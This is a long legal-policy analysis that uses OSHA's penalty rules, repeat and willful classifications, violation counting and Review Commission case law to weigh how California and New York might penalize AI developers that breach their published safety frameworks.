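The largest failure-to-abate case began on March 23, 2005, when an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 contract workers and injured at least 170 other people. That September, BP settled with OSHA for about $21 million, then OSHA's largest penalty. According to an OSHA fact sheet, BP also agreed to hire an independent auditor and carry out all the auditor's feasible recommendations. The agreement allowed BP to decline a recommendation if it explained why and said how it would otherwise protect its workers.

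BP had until September 22, 2009, to finish. BP said it completed about 660 required actions and recommendations by then. The day before the deadline, it asked to clarify its obligations and dates for five actions involving pressure-relief valves and safety control systems. OSHA refused in October and two weeks later proposed $87.4 million in penalties.

| Citations in October 2009 | Proposed | Paid |
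|---|---|---|
| 270 failures to abate the problems covered by the 2005 settlement | $56.7 million, later corrected to $50.6 million | $50.6 million, under a 2010 settlement |
| 439 new willful violations | $30.7 million | $13 million, under a 2012 settlement that left 30 citations in dispute |

The correction came after government lawyers discovered that a clerical error had duplicated 29 of the failures to abate. For each failure, OSHA charged the daily maximum of $7,000 for 30 days, or $210,000, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. The new willful violations came to $70,000 each, also the maximum, so an old problem that BP had left uncorrected cost three times as much as a new one that OSHA considered willful.

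BP insisted that it was "in full compliance with the settlement agreement," according to EHS Today's *BP Texas City Refinery Contests OSHA Citations*. It eventually paid the whole corrected penalty for failure to abate, so nobody ruled on that defense. The 2010 settlement was much more concrete than a promise to follow an auditor's feasible advice. According to OSHA's *BP Settlement Agreement Fact Sheet*, BP set aside $500 million, accepted schedules for analyzing the equipment in 28 process units, and agreed to protect workers in the meantime, shutting down a process if necessary. By July 2012, OSHA had verified that all the old violations were corrected.

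The dispute over the valves was about whether industry practice bound BP. A relief valve opens when the pressure in a vessel gets too high, but friction in the pipe leading to the valve reduces the pressure that reaches it. OSHA maintained that accepted engineering practice limited this loss to 3 percent of the pressure at which the valve was set to open. The 30 unsettled citations involved losses of 3 to 5 percent. The same issue was already before the Review Commission in a case about a BP refinery in Toledo, Ohio.

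In that case, OSHRC had to decide whether the process safety standard required BP to follow the practice that OSHA named. BP pointed out that the American Petroleum Institute allowed a loss above 3 percent if the company had done an engineering analysis, according to EHS Today's *Petroleum Refineries*. In 2018 OSHRC sided with BP on the valves. According to SAFTENG's *OSHRC differs on what constitutes RAGAGEP*, it threw out all but two of the 56 items it reviewed and assessed $7,000 for those two, which concerned a different problem. OSHA had proposed $2.87 million.

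An order to correct an AI breach could easily lead to the same argument, because AI developers have even fewer agreed practices than refineries. A court that ordered a developer to "bring its safeguards up to industry standards" would probably face a second trial over what those standards were. The court would do better to order the developer to run a named evaluation, or restore a named filter, by a certain date.

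### The same lapse on a new model

Suppose a court finds that a developer released a model without the biological-weapons evaluation its framework required. After that judgment becomes final, the developer releases its next model without the same evaluation. Under *Potlatch*, this is a repeat. The developer could argue that the models are very different, but the company in *Potlatch* unsuccessfully made much the same argument about its transformers and push buttons.

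The case is harder if the developer skips a cyberattack evaluation the second time. It has again broken its legal duty to comply with its framework, but that duty is so general that breaking it twice proves little. The dangers also differ, as they do with safety shoes and hard hats. Yet both lapses may have the same cause, such as managers who put release dates ahead of testing. Barnako's question about notice works better here than comparing the dangers. If the developer was criticized in the first judgment for a release process that let staff skip required tests, it knew it had to fix that process. If the first breach came from misreading one passage about biology, the developer had no such notice about cyber tests.

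An enforcer could also make the opposite mistake and define the danger too broadly. If the danger were defined as catastrophic risk in general, a late report and a missing safeguard would count as the same violation.

A breach would stay on the developer's record even if it rewrote its framework. The scaffold example shows that two violations can be similar even if different rules cover them, so moving or rewording a promise shouldn't stop a later breach from counting as a repeat. But a developer could avoid a repeat violation by deleting the promise, which wouldn't make anyone safer. A court could prevent this by ordering the developer to run the missed evaluation on every new model for several years, even if its framework no longer required it.

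Whether affiliated companies share a record depends on how closely they work together. In the psychiatric hospital's case, the Third Circuit treated the hospital and its management company as one employer because they had a common worksite, integrated safety operations and common management. The management company wrote most of the hospital's safety policies and employed its chief executive. A shared parent company alone would not have proved common management.

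The common-worksite requirement makes little sense for AI, since people in different cities can work on one model. A better test would be who controls testing and release. Two subsidiaries with separate safety teams might keep separate violation records, but they should share one if the same executives approve their releases. Under California's act, affiliates' revenue counts toward whether a developer is large, but the act has no rule about affiliates' violations. Without one, a company could try to start each new model with a clean record by forming a new subsidiary.

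### What New York means by "subsequent violation"

New York's RAISE Act sets a higher maximum penalty of $3 million for a "subsequent violation" but doesn't say what the violation must come after. That could be the first breach, the state's first complaint or a final judgment. The penalty clause also doesn't require the two violations to be similar.

Suppose a developer leaves a required risk rating out of three releases in one year, and the state sues over all three. If "subsequent" means only later in time, the maximum is $7 million ($1 million for the first release and $3 million for each of the other two). If it means after a final judgment, all three are first violations and the maximum is $3 million.

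The better reading requires an earlier final judgment, and probably a similar violation as well, although the text gives less support for that. The literal reading has some support, since legislators could have written "repeated" or required an earlier judgment, and they did neither. But it would let the state triple the maximum penalty for a company that nobody had yet told it was doing anything wrong. The Fourth Circuit objected to this in the 1978 decision that Barnako quoted, reasoning that until an employer learns that its precautions are inadequate, a second violation doesn't show that it needs a stronger incentive than other employers. Courts also tend to resolve serious doubts about penalties in the defendant's favor.

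It is also unclear whether New York would count a California judgment as an earlier violation. OSHA does not base federal repeat citations on violations found by states that run their own workplace-safety programs. New York should probably take the same approach, because one breach of a framework can violate both states' laws. If New York counted California's judgment on that breach, it could treat a developer's first breach as its second.

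### Penalties before the first final case

OSHA can build an employer's record quickly because an uncontested citation becomes final after 15 working days. It charged Potlatch with a repeat violation nine months after the first citation. Under California's and New York's AI acts, the attorney general has to sue, and a contested case could take years to reach a final judgment. A developer that releases a model every few months could break the same promise many times before then, and each breach would count as a first violation under a rule like the one in *Potlatch*.

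One substitute is a published warning in which the attorney general describes the breach and tells the developer how to correct it. A similar breach after that would carry the higher maximum. The warning would give the developer the notice that justifies a higher penalty. But a warning is only an accusation, and the Toledo case shows that an experienced regulator can be wrong about what a company had to do. Legislators could let the developer contest the warning and make it final if the developer did not respond within a fixed time, which would make it similar to an OSHA citation.

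The law could also count breaches that a developer admits. Anthropic's disclosure that it had finished some evaluations three days late would then have gone on its record. Nobody would need a trial to establish the facts, but developers would have a strong reason to stop admitting mistakes, since a company that concealed its breaches would look better than one that disclosed them. An admitted breach should count only if the developer failed to correct it promptly or later repeated it.

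Daily penalties would work best for a model that stays in use without a promised safeguard. They don't depend on a second breach, and the total rises until the developer adds the safeguard or withdraws the model. OSHA's version would be slow, because contesting a citation suspends the deadline for correction. An AI law could start counting days from the state's written notice but make the developer pay only if the state won. A developer with a weak defense would then have reason to fix the problem while it fought the case. A judge could pause the count if the developer reasonably believed it had complied, much as OSHA can forgive daily penalties, to avoid putting too much pressure on a developer with a strong defense.

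The count of days would also need to stop once the developer could no longer correct the breach, for example because it had published a model's weights and could not recall every copy. Charging that developer for each further day would not make anyone safer unless it could still limit the harm.

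## Calculating the penalty

After classifying a violation, OSHA uses a simple formula to calculate the penalty from its class. California and New York set a maximum penalty and tie the amount to severity, but they give judges no formula. OSHA's formula could fill some of that gap, though its measures of danger and company size are poorly suited to AI developers.

### The starting figure and the reductions

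Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, a penalty depends on the gravity of the violation and the employer's size, good faith and history. Gravity sets the starting figure, and OSHA's manual assesses it by severity and probability. Severity is high if the worst injury reasonably predictable is death, permanent disability or an irreversible illness. It is medium if the injury would put someone in the hospital for a while, and low if it would need only minor treatment. Probability is either greater or lesser, depending on such things as how many workers face the hazard, how often, and whether it has caused incidents before. Working near the hazard for four hours a day suggests greater probability, while doing an unusual task there once or twice a year suggests lesser.

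Gilmore's memorandum gives the 2026 starting figure, called the gravity-based penalty, for each combination in a serious violation:

| Severity | Greater probability | Lesser probability |
|---|---|---|
| High | $16,550 | $11,823 |
| Medium | $14,187 | $9,457 |
| Low | $11,823 | $7,093 |

OSHA then applies up to four reductions:

| Reduction | Amount | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 70%, 30% or 10% | Employers with up to 25, 100 or 250 workers nationwide |
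| Good faith | 25% or 15% | Employers with an effective safety program, or one with only incidental flaws |
| History | 20% | Employers that have never had an inspection, or whose inspections in the past five years found nothing serious |
| Quick fix | 15% | Employers that permanently correct the hazard, usually within five days |

Each percentage reduction applies to the amount left after the previous one. Suppose a company with 60 employees has an unguarded platform 30 feet up, which one worker visits twice a year to change a filter. A fall could kill the worker but is unlikely, so the penalty starts at $11,823. The company has a good safety program with a few gaps, has never been inspected, and installs a permanent guardrail within three days.

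| Step | Penalty left |
|---|---|
| Starting figure | $11,823 |
| Less 30% for size | $8,276 |
| Less 15% for good faith | $7,035 |
| Less 20% for history | $5,628 |
| Less 15% for the quick fix | $4,784 |

If OSHA added the percentages together instead, it would take off 80 percent and leave only $2,365. The company's penalty is close to federal OSHA's average for serious violations, which was $4,678 in fiscal year 2025, according to the AFL-CIO union federation's annual report, summarized in EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*.

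The formula has recently become more lenient. Gilmore explains that in July 2025 OSHA raised the history reduction from 10 percent to 20, and the size reduction for employers with 11 to 25 workers from 60 percent to 70. Under the old history reduction, the company with the platform would have owed $5,382. OSHA's 2020 manual also gave employers only about a day to earn the quick-fix reduction. An area director can still withhold reductions, for instance after a death or if the employer has not paid earlier penalties.

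The main weakness of this scale for AI is that it gives the same high severity rating to a hazard that could kill one person and a hazard that could kill a thousand. The number of people exposed counts only toward probability. Nearly every serious breach of a safety framework would be rated high severity. A legislature would need to add levels above that, perhaps one for risks to more than 50 people, the number in California's definition of catastrophic risk, and another for risks to thousands.

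The crude probability scale, however, suits AI fairly well. A judge can often tell a brief lapse in a private trial from a long one in a public product, even though nobody can say whether a missing safeguard has a one in a thousand or one in a million chance of leading to an attack. A wrong choice also has a limited effect, since moving a deadly hazard from greater to lesser probability lowers the starting penalty by only 29 percent.

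OSHA gives a good-faith reduction to employers that have a working safety program. The law already requires large AI developers to have a safety framework, so merely having one deserves no credit. A court could reserve the reduction for developers that can prove they used their framework, with records of finished evaluations or of releases that their safety staff delayed. OSHA looks for similar proof, such as minutes of safety meetings and training records.

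### What a repeat or willful finding changes

Suppose the unguarded platform belongs to a company that has more than 250 employees and an earlier, final OSHA citation for a similar violation. OSHA multiplies the starting figure by five for a first repeat, which gives $59,115, and by ten for a second, which gives $118,230. The company is too large for a size reduction, and repeat violations don't qualify for the other three reductions.

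Smaller employers face multipliers of two and five, although an area director can go up to ten. The 60-employee company would pay $16,552 for a first repeat, which is the starting figure doubled and then reduced by 30 percent for size. That is about three and a half times its original $4,784 penalty, because the company also loses its other reductions.

The table shows which reductions remain available for each kind of violation.

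| Violation | Size | Good faith | History | Quick fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, low or moderate gravity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Serious, high gravity | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Repeat | Yes | No | No | No |
| Willful | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Failure to abate | Yes | No | No | No |

An employer with a repeat or willful violation also loses its good-faith reduction on every other violation OSHA finds in the same inspection, so one willful violation can raise the penalties for a dozen ordinary ones.

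OSHA's current manual has no chart of starting penalties for serious willful violations, but the 2016 edition did. Haynes Boone's *OSHA Provides Information Regarding New Fine Amount Calculations* (2016) reports that those penalties started at $124,709 for high gravity, $106,890 for moderate and $89,080 for low, about ten times the three highest figures for serious violations that year. If OSHA still uses that ratio, the 2026 figures would be roughly $165,500, $141,900 and $118,200. J. J. Keller's *Penalty factors*, a compliance guide, puts penalties for repeat and willful violations at five to ten times the ordinary figure.

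On the 2016 chart, even the least grave willful violation started at 71 percent of the maximum, so the finding of willfulness affected the penalty much more than the danger did. Companies with 20 or fewer workers get an 80 percent reduction for their size on a serious willful violation, but no reduction can take the penalty below the legal minimum of $11,823.

Indiana, which runs its own workplace-safety program, also considers the harm that resulted. The maximum penalty for a knowing violation is $70,000, or $132,598 if the violation contributed to a worker's death, according to IOSHA's *Penalties*, a chapter of the state's manual. Two employers who knowingly took the same risk can therefore face very different maximums because of luck. The same would happen if a California judge equated the "severity" of an AI breach with the harm it caused. The federal approach is better for AI, because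 a penalty imposed only after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it.

### Counting violations

The number of violations can matter more than their class. Ten serious violations at $16,550 each cost $165,500, almost exactly as much as one willful violation at the maximum penalty.

OSHA normally limits how many breaches it penalizes separately. It can combine several breaches of one standard into a single item, and group closely related breaches of different standards if they amount to one dangerous condition. The employer then pays one penalty, based on at least the worst breach. But OSHA's *Violation Grouping and Discretionary Ungrouping* (2024) lets area directors cite breaches separately if each needs a different correction. They are to consider doing so after a death or a release of dangerous chemicals, for example, or if the employer has a bad record.

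At the other extreme, the "egregious" policy of 1990 lets OSHA charge a separate penalty for every instance of a willful violation. OSHA historically did this fewer than twenty times a year, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2023), a free-market legal group. In January 2023 OSHA extended per-instance penalties to some high-gravity serious violations. OSHA's *Instance-by-Instance Citation Policy for Serious, Repeat, and Other-Than-Serious Violations* (2024) then extended them to serious and repeat violations of any standard.

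The two main legal limits on this power are that the standard's wording must allow separate counting and that the instances must not all be fixable by a single correction. Ten presses without guards can count as ten violations, because each press needs its own guard. Ten roofers near an unguarded edge may count as one violation if a guardrail the company already had on site would have protected them all. If each roofer needed a separate harness, OSHA could count ten. OSHA must also prove the employer's knowledge and the workers' exposure for each instance.

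The second limit comes from a case over a reactor explosion at a fertilizer plant in Lake Charles, Louisiana, in July 1992, which scattered debris over 600 acres. OSHA alleged that the owner, Arcadian, had detected leaks in the reactor's lining and done nothing about them. No specific standard applied, so OSHA cited the company under the general duty clause. It counted one willful violation for each of the 87 employees in danger, at $50,000 each, for a total of $4.35 million.

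In *Reich v. Arcadian Corporation* (1997), the Fifth Circuit rejected that per-employee count. The government had argued that the clause creates a separate duty to every worker because it requires a safe workplace for "each of his employees." The court read those words to mean only that the duty covers all employees, including unusually vulnerable ones. It held that the hazardous condition itself is the violation, and an OSHA official had admitted that Arcadian needed to correct the reactor only once. On that reading, Arcadian could have owed at most $70,000. The government objected that this would hardly deter a large employer, and the court replied that the argument should be made to Congress. It added that the number of people in danger could still raise the penalty as part of the violation's gravity.

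The wording of a specific standard can change how many violations OSHA can charge. In a later Fifth Circuit case, a building owner had used 11 workers to remove asbestos without training them or giving them respirators. OSHA charged one training violation and one respirator violation for each worker, 22 in all. According to ICW Group, an insurer, the court held that failing to supply respirators was a single offense, but that failing to train could in theory be a separate offense for each worker. OSHA's regulations now impose a separate duty to each worker for both training and protective equipment, so an employer in the same position today could face all 22 violations.

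### What counts as one AI violation

California's penalty applies "per violation," in the text that Public.Law reproduces, but the act does not define the unit. Suppose a developer skips one evaluation that its framework requires. It releases the model in three sizes, leaves all three available for 90 days, and announces that it has completed every required test. The state could count the breach in several ways:

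| Unit | Violations | Maximum in California |
|---|---|---|
| The skipped test | 1 | $1 million |
| The skipped test and the false statement | 2 | $2 million |
| Each of the three models | 3 | $3 million |
| Each day of availability | 90 | $90 million |

The false statement should clearly count as a separate violation, because the act lists it as a different kind of failure and running the missing test would not correct what the developer told the public. Copies of the statement on the developer's website and in its release report look more like one violation.

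OSHA's question about corrections helps count the violations when a developer leaves three versions of a model untested. The developer committed one violation if testing the largest version would have satisfied the framework for all three, and three violations if the framework requires a separate test of each. A developer that skips its biology, cyberattack and autonomy tests has probably committed three violations, even if an executive cancelled them all in one email, because each omission needs a different test to correct it.

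Daily counting has the weakest support in the text. California's act does not mention days, whereas New York's legislators explicitly set a daily penalty for missing disclosure statements. The state could have a stronger case for daily counting if the framework barred any use of an untested model, since each day of use would then arguably break that commitment again. Even so, a court would probably hesitate to turn one missed test into a $90 million penalty without clearer statutory language.

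Counting people would be worse still. A widely used model has hundreds of millions of users, and a dangerous one could threaten people who have never used it. It would be more sensible to follow *Arcadian* and treat the number of people in danger as part of severity.

A developer could also reduce the number of violations by wording its framework vaguely. If it promises "a program of pre-release evaluations" rather than five named tests, it can argue that skipping all five tests broke only one promise. A legislature could prevent this by making each missing test or safeguard that the framework requires a separate violation for each model. Courts could still group breaches that have a single cause. For example, a developer that skips a test will also have no results to publish, and it should not automatically pay twice for that.

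### One company, three releases

A hypothetical case shows how much the schemes differ. A developer with $30 billion in annual revenue promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test each new model for help with biological weapons before release. It releases one model without the test because the employee who arranges such tests has left and nobody notices. Its executives, who know what the framework requires, skip the test for the next model to beat a competitor, then do the same with a third.

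The table assumes that each release is one violation that created a material risk, and that each case ends in a final judgment before the next release. It also assumes that each model cost $500 million in computing power to train, which affects the penalty only under California's vetoed SB 1047.

| Scheme | Oversight | Knowing breach | Second knowing breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA's 2026 maximums | $16,550 | $165,514 | $165,514 |
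| California's dropped tiers | $100,000 | $1 million | $10 million |
| California's enacted cap | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| New York's caps | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| SB 1047 | $50 million | $150 million | $150 million |
| 3% of turnover, as in the EU | $900 million | $900 million | $900 million |

The last two rows assume that the breach also met those laws' other conditions, such as an imminent risk to public safety under SB 1047 or a breach of the AI Act's own duties. In the row for the dropped tiers, the second release counts as the first violation in the top tier, which is the natural reading but not the only one.

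The penalties under the dropped tiers also depend heavily on the assumption about material risk. Without it, the maximums fall to $10,000 for the oversight and $100,000 for each knowing breach. The developer could also erase the penalty for the oversight by having the laboratory run the test within 30 days. For the third release, proof of a material risk raises the maximum penalty by $9.9 million.

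Only the dropped tiers would raise the maximum at every step. But the company earns about $57,000 a minute, so it would earn the $10 million in roughly three hours. It would earn California's $1 million in about 17 minutes, and the total for ten separate proven violations in less than three hours. The European maximum, at 11 days' revenue, is the only one large enough that the company would be sure to notice it, yet it is the same for a scheduling mistake as for a deliberate second offense.

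### Tying the maximum to the developer

OSHA's formula lowers penalties for small businesses but does not raise them for large ones. An employer with 251 workers has the same starting figure and the same maximum as one with 250,000. Headcount would be an especially poor measure of size for AI developers, which can earn billions of dollars with a few thousand employees.

Revenue is a better measure. Companies already report it to tax authorities and usually to investors, and it is harder to manipulate than profit. A legislature could keep the proportions of California's dropped tiers but set each one as a share of revenue. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold in the enacted law, the four maximums range from 0.002 percent to 2 percent of a year's revenue. The same percentages produce much larger amounts for the developer with $30 billion:

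| Dropped tier | Share of $500 million | Same share of $30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.002% | $600,000 |
| $100,000 | 0.02% | $6 million |
| $1 million | 0.2% | $60 million |
| $10 million | 2% | $600 million |

The lowest tier could stay at a fixed amount, since a late report from a large company is not much worse than one from a small company. The main objection to basing the other maximums on revenue is that conglomerates would face larger penalties because of income unrelated to AI. A company with $300 billion in revenue, most of it from advertising, would face a maximum of $6 billion for a breach that could cost a specialized AI developer $600 million. Counting only AI revenue would seem fairer, but a company that builds its models into a search engine or an office suite could argue for years about how much of its income comes from AI. It is simpler to base the maximum on total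 revenue and let the judge choose a lower amount.

The judge could also consider what the developer gained. Suppose that skipping the laboratory's test let the company release its second model four weeks early, and that each week brought $40 million in extra profit. The company gained $160 million, so even a $60 million penalty would leave it $100 million better off. To address this, a law could allow a penalty of up to the tier's maximum or twice the gain, whichever is higher.

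It would be difficult to prove how much a company gained by releasing a model early. The state would have to show how much the company would have earned if it had waited, and some customers might have bought the model a month later anyway. Internal sales forecasts would help, particularly if executives used them to justify the early release. Profit should not be the only measure, because a careless developer may gain nothing from an oversight that endangers thousands of people.

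Training cost is specific to the model rather than the whole company, which avoids the problem with conglomerates. In the invented case, however, SB 1047's 10 percent of training cost comes to less than 0.2 percent of the developer's revenue. Developers also build new models on top of old ones, so they could dispute which computing costs count. Revenue is the most practical basis for a maximum penalty, and profit is a reason to raise it after a deliberate breach.

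### Court orders and criminal charges

An order to act can cost a large company more than a fine, but the penalty section of California's AI act allows only monetary penalties. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California is seeking an injunction under other statutes.

Suppose a court ordered the developer in the invented case to withhold its next model until the outside laboratory had tested it. If the new model would bring in a tenth of the company's revenue, each week of delay would postpone or eliminate about $58 million in sales. Unlike a fine, the order would also get the missing test done. A judge would need to be fairly sure of the breach before issuing the order, because the developer could not recover those weeks if an appeals court later ruled in its favor.

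Criminal penalties are a weak last resort in workplace law. When an employer's willful violation of a specific rule causes a worker's death, the maximum prison term for a first conviction is six months. According to AFL-CIO figures in EHS Today, prosecutors have brought charges under the act over 144 worker deaths since 1970, fewer than three a year. In 2024, 5,070 workers died from injuries on the job. The union federation also found that the current administration had made no criminal referrals under the act. In fiscal year 2025, the median federal penalty in a case involving a worker's death was $16,550, the maximum for one serious violation.

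A similar crime for AI developers would be even harder to prosecute. The government would have to prove that someone at the company willfully breached the framework and that the breach caused a death, even though the death might also have depended on a criminal's decision to misuse the model. It also could not bring this charge against a developer whose willful breach happened to kill nobody.

Another offense in the Occupational Safety and Health Act, knowingly giving the government false information, would transfer more easily. It does not require a death, and prosecutors can prove it from documents. California's enforcement depends largely on what developers report about their own tests and incidents, so an executive who knowingly sends the state a false report weakens that enforcement even if the model never hurts anyone.

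## Who decides, and how cases are contested and settled

OSHA uses its penalty formula only to propose a penalty, which an employer can contest before the Review Commission and then in a federal appeals court. California and New York have no such agency stage for breaches of AI safety frameworks, so a court decides both whether the developer broke its framework and how much it owes.

How cases are decided and contested affects whether graded penalties work. The top review body in the workplace-safety system has been unable to decide a case for about three and a half years, and many citations change class in private settlement talks long before they would reach it.

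### An agency's citation and an attorney general's lawsuit

The agency route is fast when nobody objects. OSHA issues a citation within six months of an inspection, according to *OSHA's Discount on Danger* (McCluskey, McGarity and colleagues, 2016), a report for the Center for Progressive Reform, which favors stronger regulation. An employer that does not contest the citation is bound by it 15 working days later. An attorney general can start just as quickly. California, for example, sued OpenAI about four months after the attack on Hugging Face. But a large developer will answer the complaint, and the state has no violation on record until it wins or settles.

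Contested workplace cases are slow too. Since 2015, the time Review Commission judges take per case has grown from less than 18 months to more than two years, although their caseload fell by more than half, according to an Investigate Midwest analysis republished by Sentient Media. Higher penalties also lead to more contests. Employers in Oregon, which runs its own workplace-safety program, filed about 15 to 20 appeals a month before the state raised its penalties in 2023 and now file 60 to 70, according to Oregon OSHA (2026).

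The Commission's dozen or so judges hear only workplace cases, while a California judge might hear one dispute over an AI framework in an entire career. This lack of experience is a reason to create a specialist AI tribunal, but the tribunal would have very few cases. OSHA inspects tens of thousands of workplaces a year, and only twelve companies had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025. A court that hears one such case every few years can get most of the expertise it needs from witnesses.

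Agencies aren't always consistent, even with a detailed manual. ASIS International, a security-industry association, reported on figures about OSHA's work that Senator Elizabeth Warren had obtained. From April through September 2025, inspections fell by 20 percent from a year earlier, but inspections that found willful violations fell by 42 percent. Warren and other senators suspected that someone was encouraging inspectors to cite lesser violations. The figures alone don't prove this, because OSHA may also have inspected different kinds of workplaces. State attorneys general could be even less consistent, since California and New York can both sue over the same sentence in a framework and two judges can read it differently.

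### Who would write the penalty manual

OSHA's manual governs only what OSHA proposes and does not bind the Review Commission, so an attorney general could publish something similar without any new power. For instance, California's attorney general could announce that the state will ask for a penalty of at least $500,000 when a developer knowingly skips a test that its framework makes a condition of release. A judge could ignore that figure but would have a starting point, and developers would know roughly what to expect.

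The legislature has not given California's attorney general a broader role. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the office write regulations only to update the definition of a large developer. The vetoed SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models, which would have been a more natural choice to write regulations.

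New York's Department of Financial Services is a better candidate, because it can write rules under the amended RAISE Act. Its power over penalties is doubtful, since the act lets the attorney general seek them and ties the amount to severity. A rule that set a fixed penalty for skipping an evaluation would invite a lawsuit. The department could more safely issue guidance on how to judge severity, such as how to tell a direct barrier from a reporting duty, and leave the amount to the court. An office that deals with developers every year would then make the technical judgments.

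### A tribunal that cannot decide

The Review Commission needs two of its three members to decide a case, and it has lacked them since 2023 (Parker Poe, *Senate Approves OSHA Review Commissioner*, 2025). Its last member, Cynthia Attwood, retired in April 2025, and it had no members for six months. Jonathan Snare joined in November 2025 (OSHRC, 2025). Michael Doyle was among the nominees at a Senate HELP Committee session in mid-November 2026 (*Nominations*, 2026), and his confirmation would give the Commission its second member.

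The Commission decided no cases in July 2026 and had 36 waiting at the end of the month, according to OSHRC's *Commission Monthly Case Activity for July 2026* (2026). The first case listed in OSHRC's *Commissioners’ Monthly Docket Report at Close of Business on May 31, 2026* (2026), Midvale Paper Box Company, reached the commissioners in October 2021. They didn't lose their quorum until more than a year later, so the vacancies explain only part of the delay.

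Thirty-six cases are a small fraction of OSHA's work, but none can support a repeat citation yet, and the contested hazards may remain uncorrected.

A commission with one member can delay a case more than a commission with none. Any single member can send a judge's decision to the full Commission, as Mondaq explains, but one member cannot decide the case alone, so it stays open. With no members, the judge's decision would become final. In December 2024, two House Democrats asked Attwood to stop sending cases to a commission that could not hear them, according to Bloomberg Law's *House Democrats Raise Concern for OSHRC Backlog, Judge Vacancies* (2024). The practice has continued under Snare, and OSHRC (2026) announced another such case on September 30, 2026.

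The Review Commission's counterpart for mines faced the same problem. In May 2026 the administration fired one of its members, and it was then on course to lose its quorum in August, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mine-Safety Agency Shakeup Will Bring Backlog to Review Process* (2026). An AI law that relied on a special tribunal should specify what happens when the seats are empty. The simplest rule would make a judge's decision final if the tribunal could not hear the appeal within, say, 90 days, and let the losing party go straight to court.

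### When a federal penalty needs a jury

If Congress wanted an AI agency to impose penalties, it would also have to consider the Seventh Amendment, which preserves the right to a jury in many federal civil cases. The amendment does not bind the states, so it does not directly obstruct California's or New York's law.

In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Supreme Court let the Review Commission rule on OSHA's penalties without a jury because Congress had created new safety duties that judge-made common law had never recognized. The Court decided the case together with that of Frank Irey, the contractor whose trench collapsed in 1972. OSHA had called Irey's violation willful, so the right to a jury did not depend on whether the breach was deliberate.

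In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court required a jury trial when the Securities and Exchange Commission sought penalties for securities fraud, because people had sued one another for fraud since before the country's founding. It left *Atlas Roofing* in place, reasoning that workplace standards resemble a "detailed building code." Lower courts have since had to decide which of the two precedents other penalties and orders resemble. Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026) describes several of their decisions:

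| Case | What the agency acted against | Could the agency decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| *Axalta* | Breaking technical rules for flying hazardous materials | Yes |
| *Sligo Creek* | Breaking health and safety rules for nursing homes | Yes |
| *Sun Valley* | Failing to give farmworkers the housing and kitchen access in their job order | No, though the Supreme Court has agreed to review the case |
| *Texas Tobacco Barn* | Selling unauthorized flavored vapes | No |
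| *Intuit* | Deceptive advertising | No, even though the agency sought an order and not a fine |

The vape case shows that *Jarkesy* can apply to a public-health rule. The Fifth Circuit compared the claim over selling unauthorized vapes to old lawsuits over bad food and wine, and rejected the government's argument that Congress had created something new.

Employers are also attacking *Atlas Roofing* directly. OSHA cited Willmore Lumber and proposed a $2,765 penalty after an inspector said he saw employees driving forklifts without seatbelts. The company has asked a federal court to hold OSHA's whole in-house enforcement process unconstitutional. Its lawyers at the Pacific Legal Foundation say in *Federal lawsuit challenges the constitutionality of OSHA's in-house enforcement process* that it moved in July 2026 for judgment without a trial. In another case, the Department of Labor (2025) opposed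 an employer that made a similar jury-trial argument to the Review Commission. If *Atlas Roofing* were overruled, OSHA would be worse off than the SEC, which can take its cases to court instead. As Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in her *Jarkesy* dissent, workplace penalties can go only through the agency process.

### Whether a broken promise is more like fraud or an unguarded edge

A breach of an AI framework could fit either precedent, depending on what the government accuses the developer of doing. If a company falsely announces that it has run every required test, a claim over the announcement resembles a fraud claim, and *Jarkesy* and *Intuit* both suggest that it belongs in court. A penalty for filing a required report late has no obvious counterpart in the common law and looks much more like a penalty for a workplace violation.

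Skipping the test itself is harder to classify. A claim over the skipped test differs from fraud because the government would not have to show that the developer meant to deceive anyone or that anyone relied on the promise. The government could also seek a penalty when nobody had been harmed, which helped its case in *Sligo Creek*. But the government set the detailed requirements in the workplace, aviation and nursing-home rules, while an AI law that said only "comply with your framework" would leave all the detail to the company.

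That makes *Sun Valley* the most worrying precedent for an AI agency. The Third Circuit treated the job order as a contract between the farm and its workers, so the Labor Department's case was like a suit for breach of contract. A developer would argue that its framework is also a promise. The government's best reply is that the farm owed the housing to particular workers, who could have sued for it under ordinary contract law, while a safety framework is not an agreement with anyone. Under current law, that difference probably makes a skipped test more like a safety violation than like fraud or a breach of contract. The Supreme Court could change that when it decides *Sun Valley*.

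Congress could strengthen the government's position by writing the main duties into the statute, for example by requiring a biological-weapons evaluation before release. A broad duty to avoid unreasonable risk would weaken that position because it would resemble negligence, a familiar common-law claim.

### A fine that binds nobody until a jury agrees

A June 2026 Supreme Court decision offers a way around the problem. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined AT&T about $57 million over its handling of customers' location data, and AT&T argued that it was entitled to a jury first. The Court ruled against AT&T, eight to one. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the FCC cannot collect such a fine itself. If a company refuses to pay, the Justice Department has to sue and prove the case to a jury from the beginning, with no deference to the FCC's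 findings. The fine earns no interest in the meantime, and the company owes nothing extra for refusing.

An AI agency could use the same design. Its specialists would investigate, classify the breach and publish a proposed penalty with reasons, and a developer that disagreed would get a full trial. This would produce the written explanations that California's and New York's laws lack, without letting the agency make the final decision.

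But this design makes repeat violations harder to establish. The FCC may not use a fine against a company in other FCC proceedings until the company pays or a court orders it to. An AI agency under the same restriction could not treat an unpaid fine as a first violation. The Justice Department has five years to sue, and the Supreme Court has said that it "may—but need not—" do so. A developer could refuse to pay, release a dozen more models and still have a clean record. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the agency bring its own lawsuits and setting a much shorter deadline.

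### What employers buy in a settlement

Most OSHA cases end without a trial, usually after an informal conference with the area director. Under OSHA's manual, the director can reclassify a willful violation as serious, or a serious one as other-than-serious, and can reduce or withdraw the penalty. The employer must either show that it has corrected the violations or commit to correcting them by the deadlines, and it must also show that it is improving its safety program. If the employer contests the citation, it loses the area director's offer.

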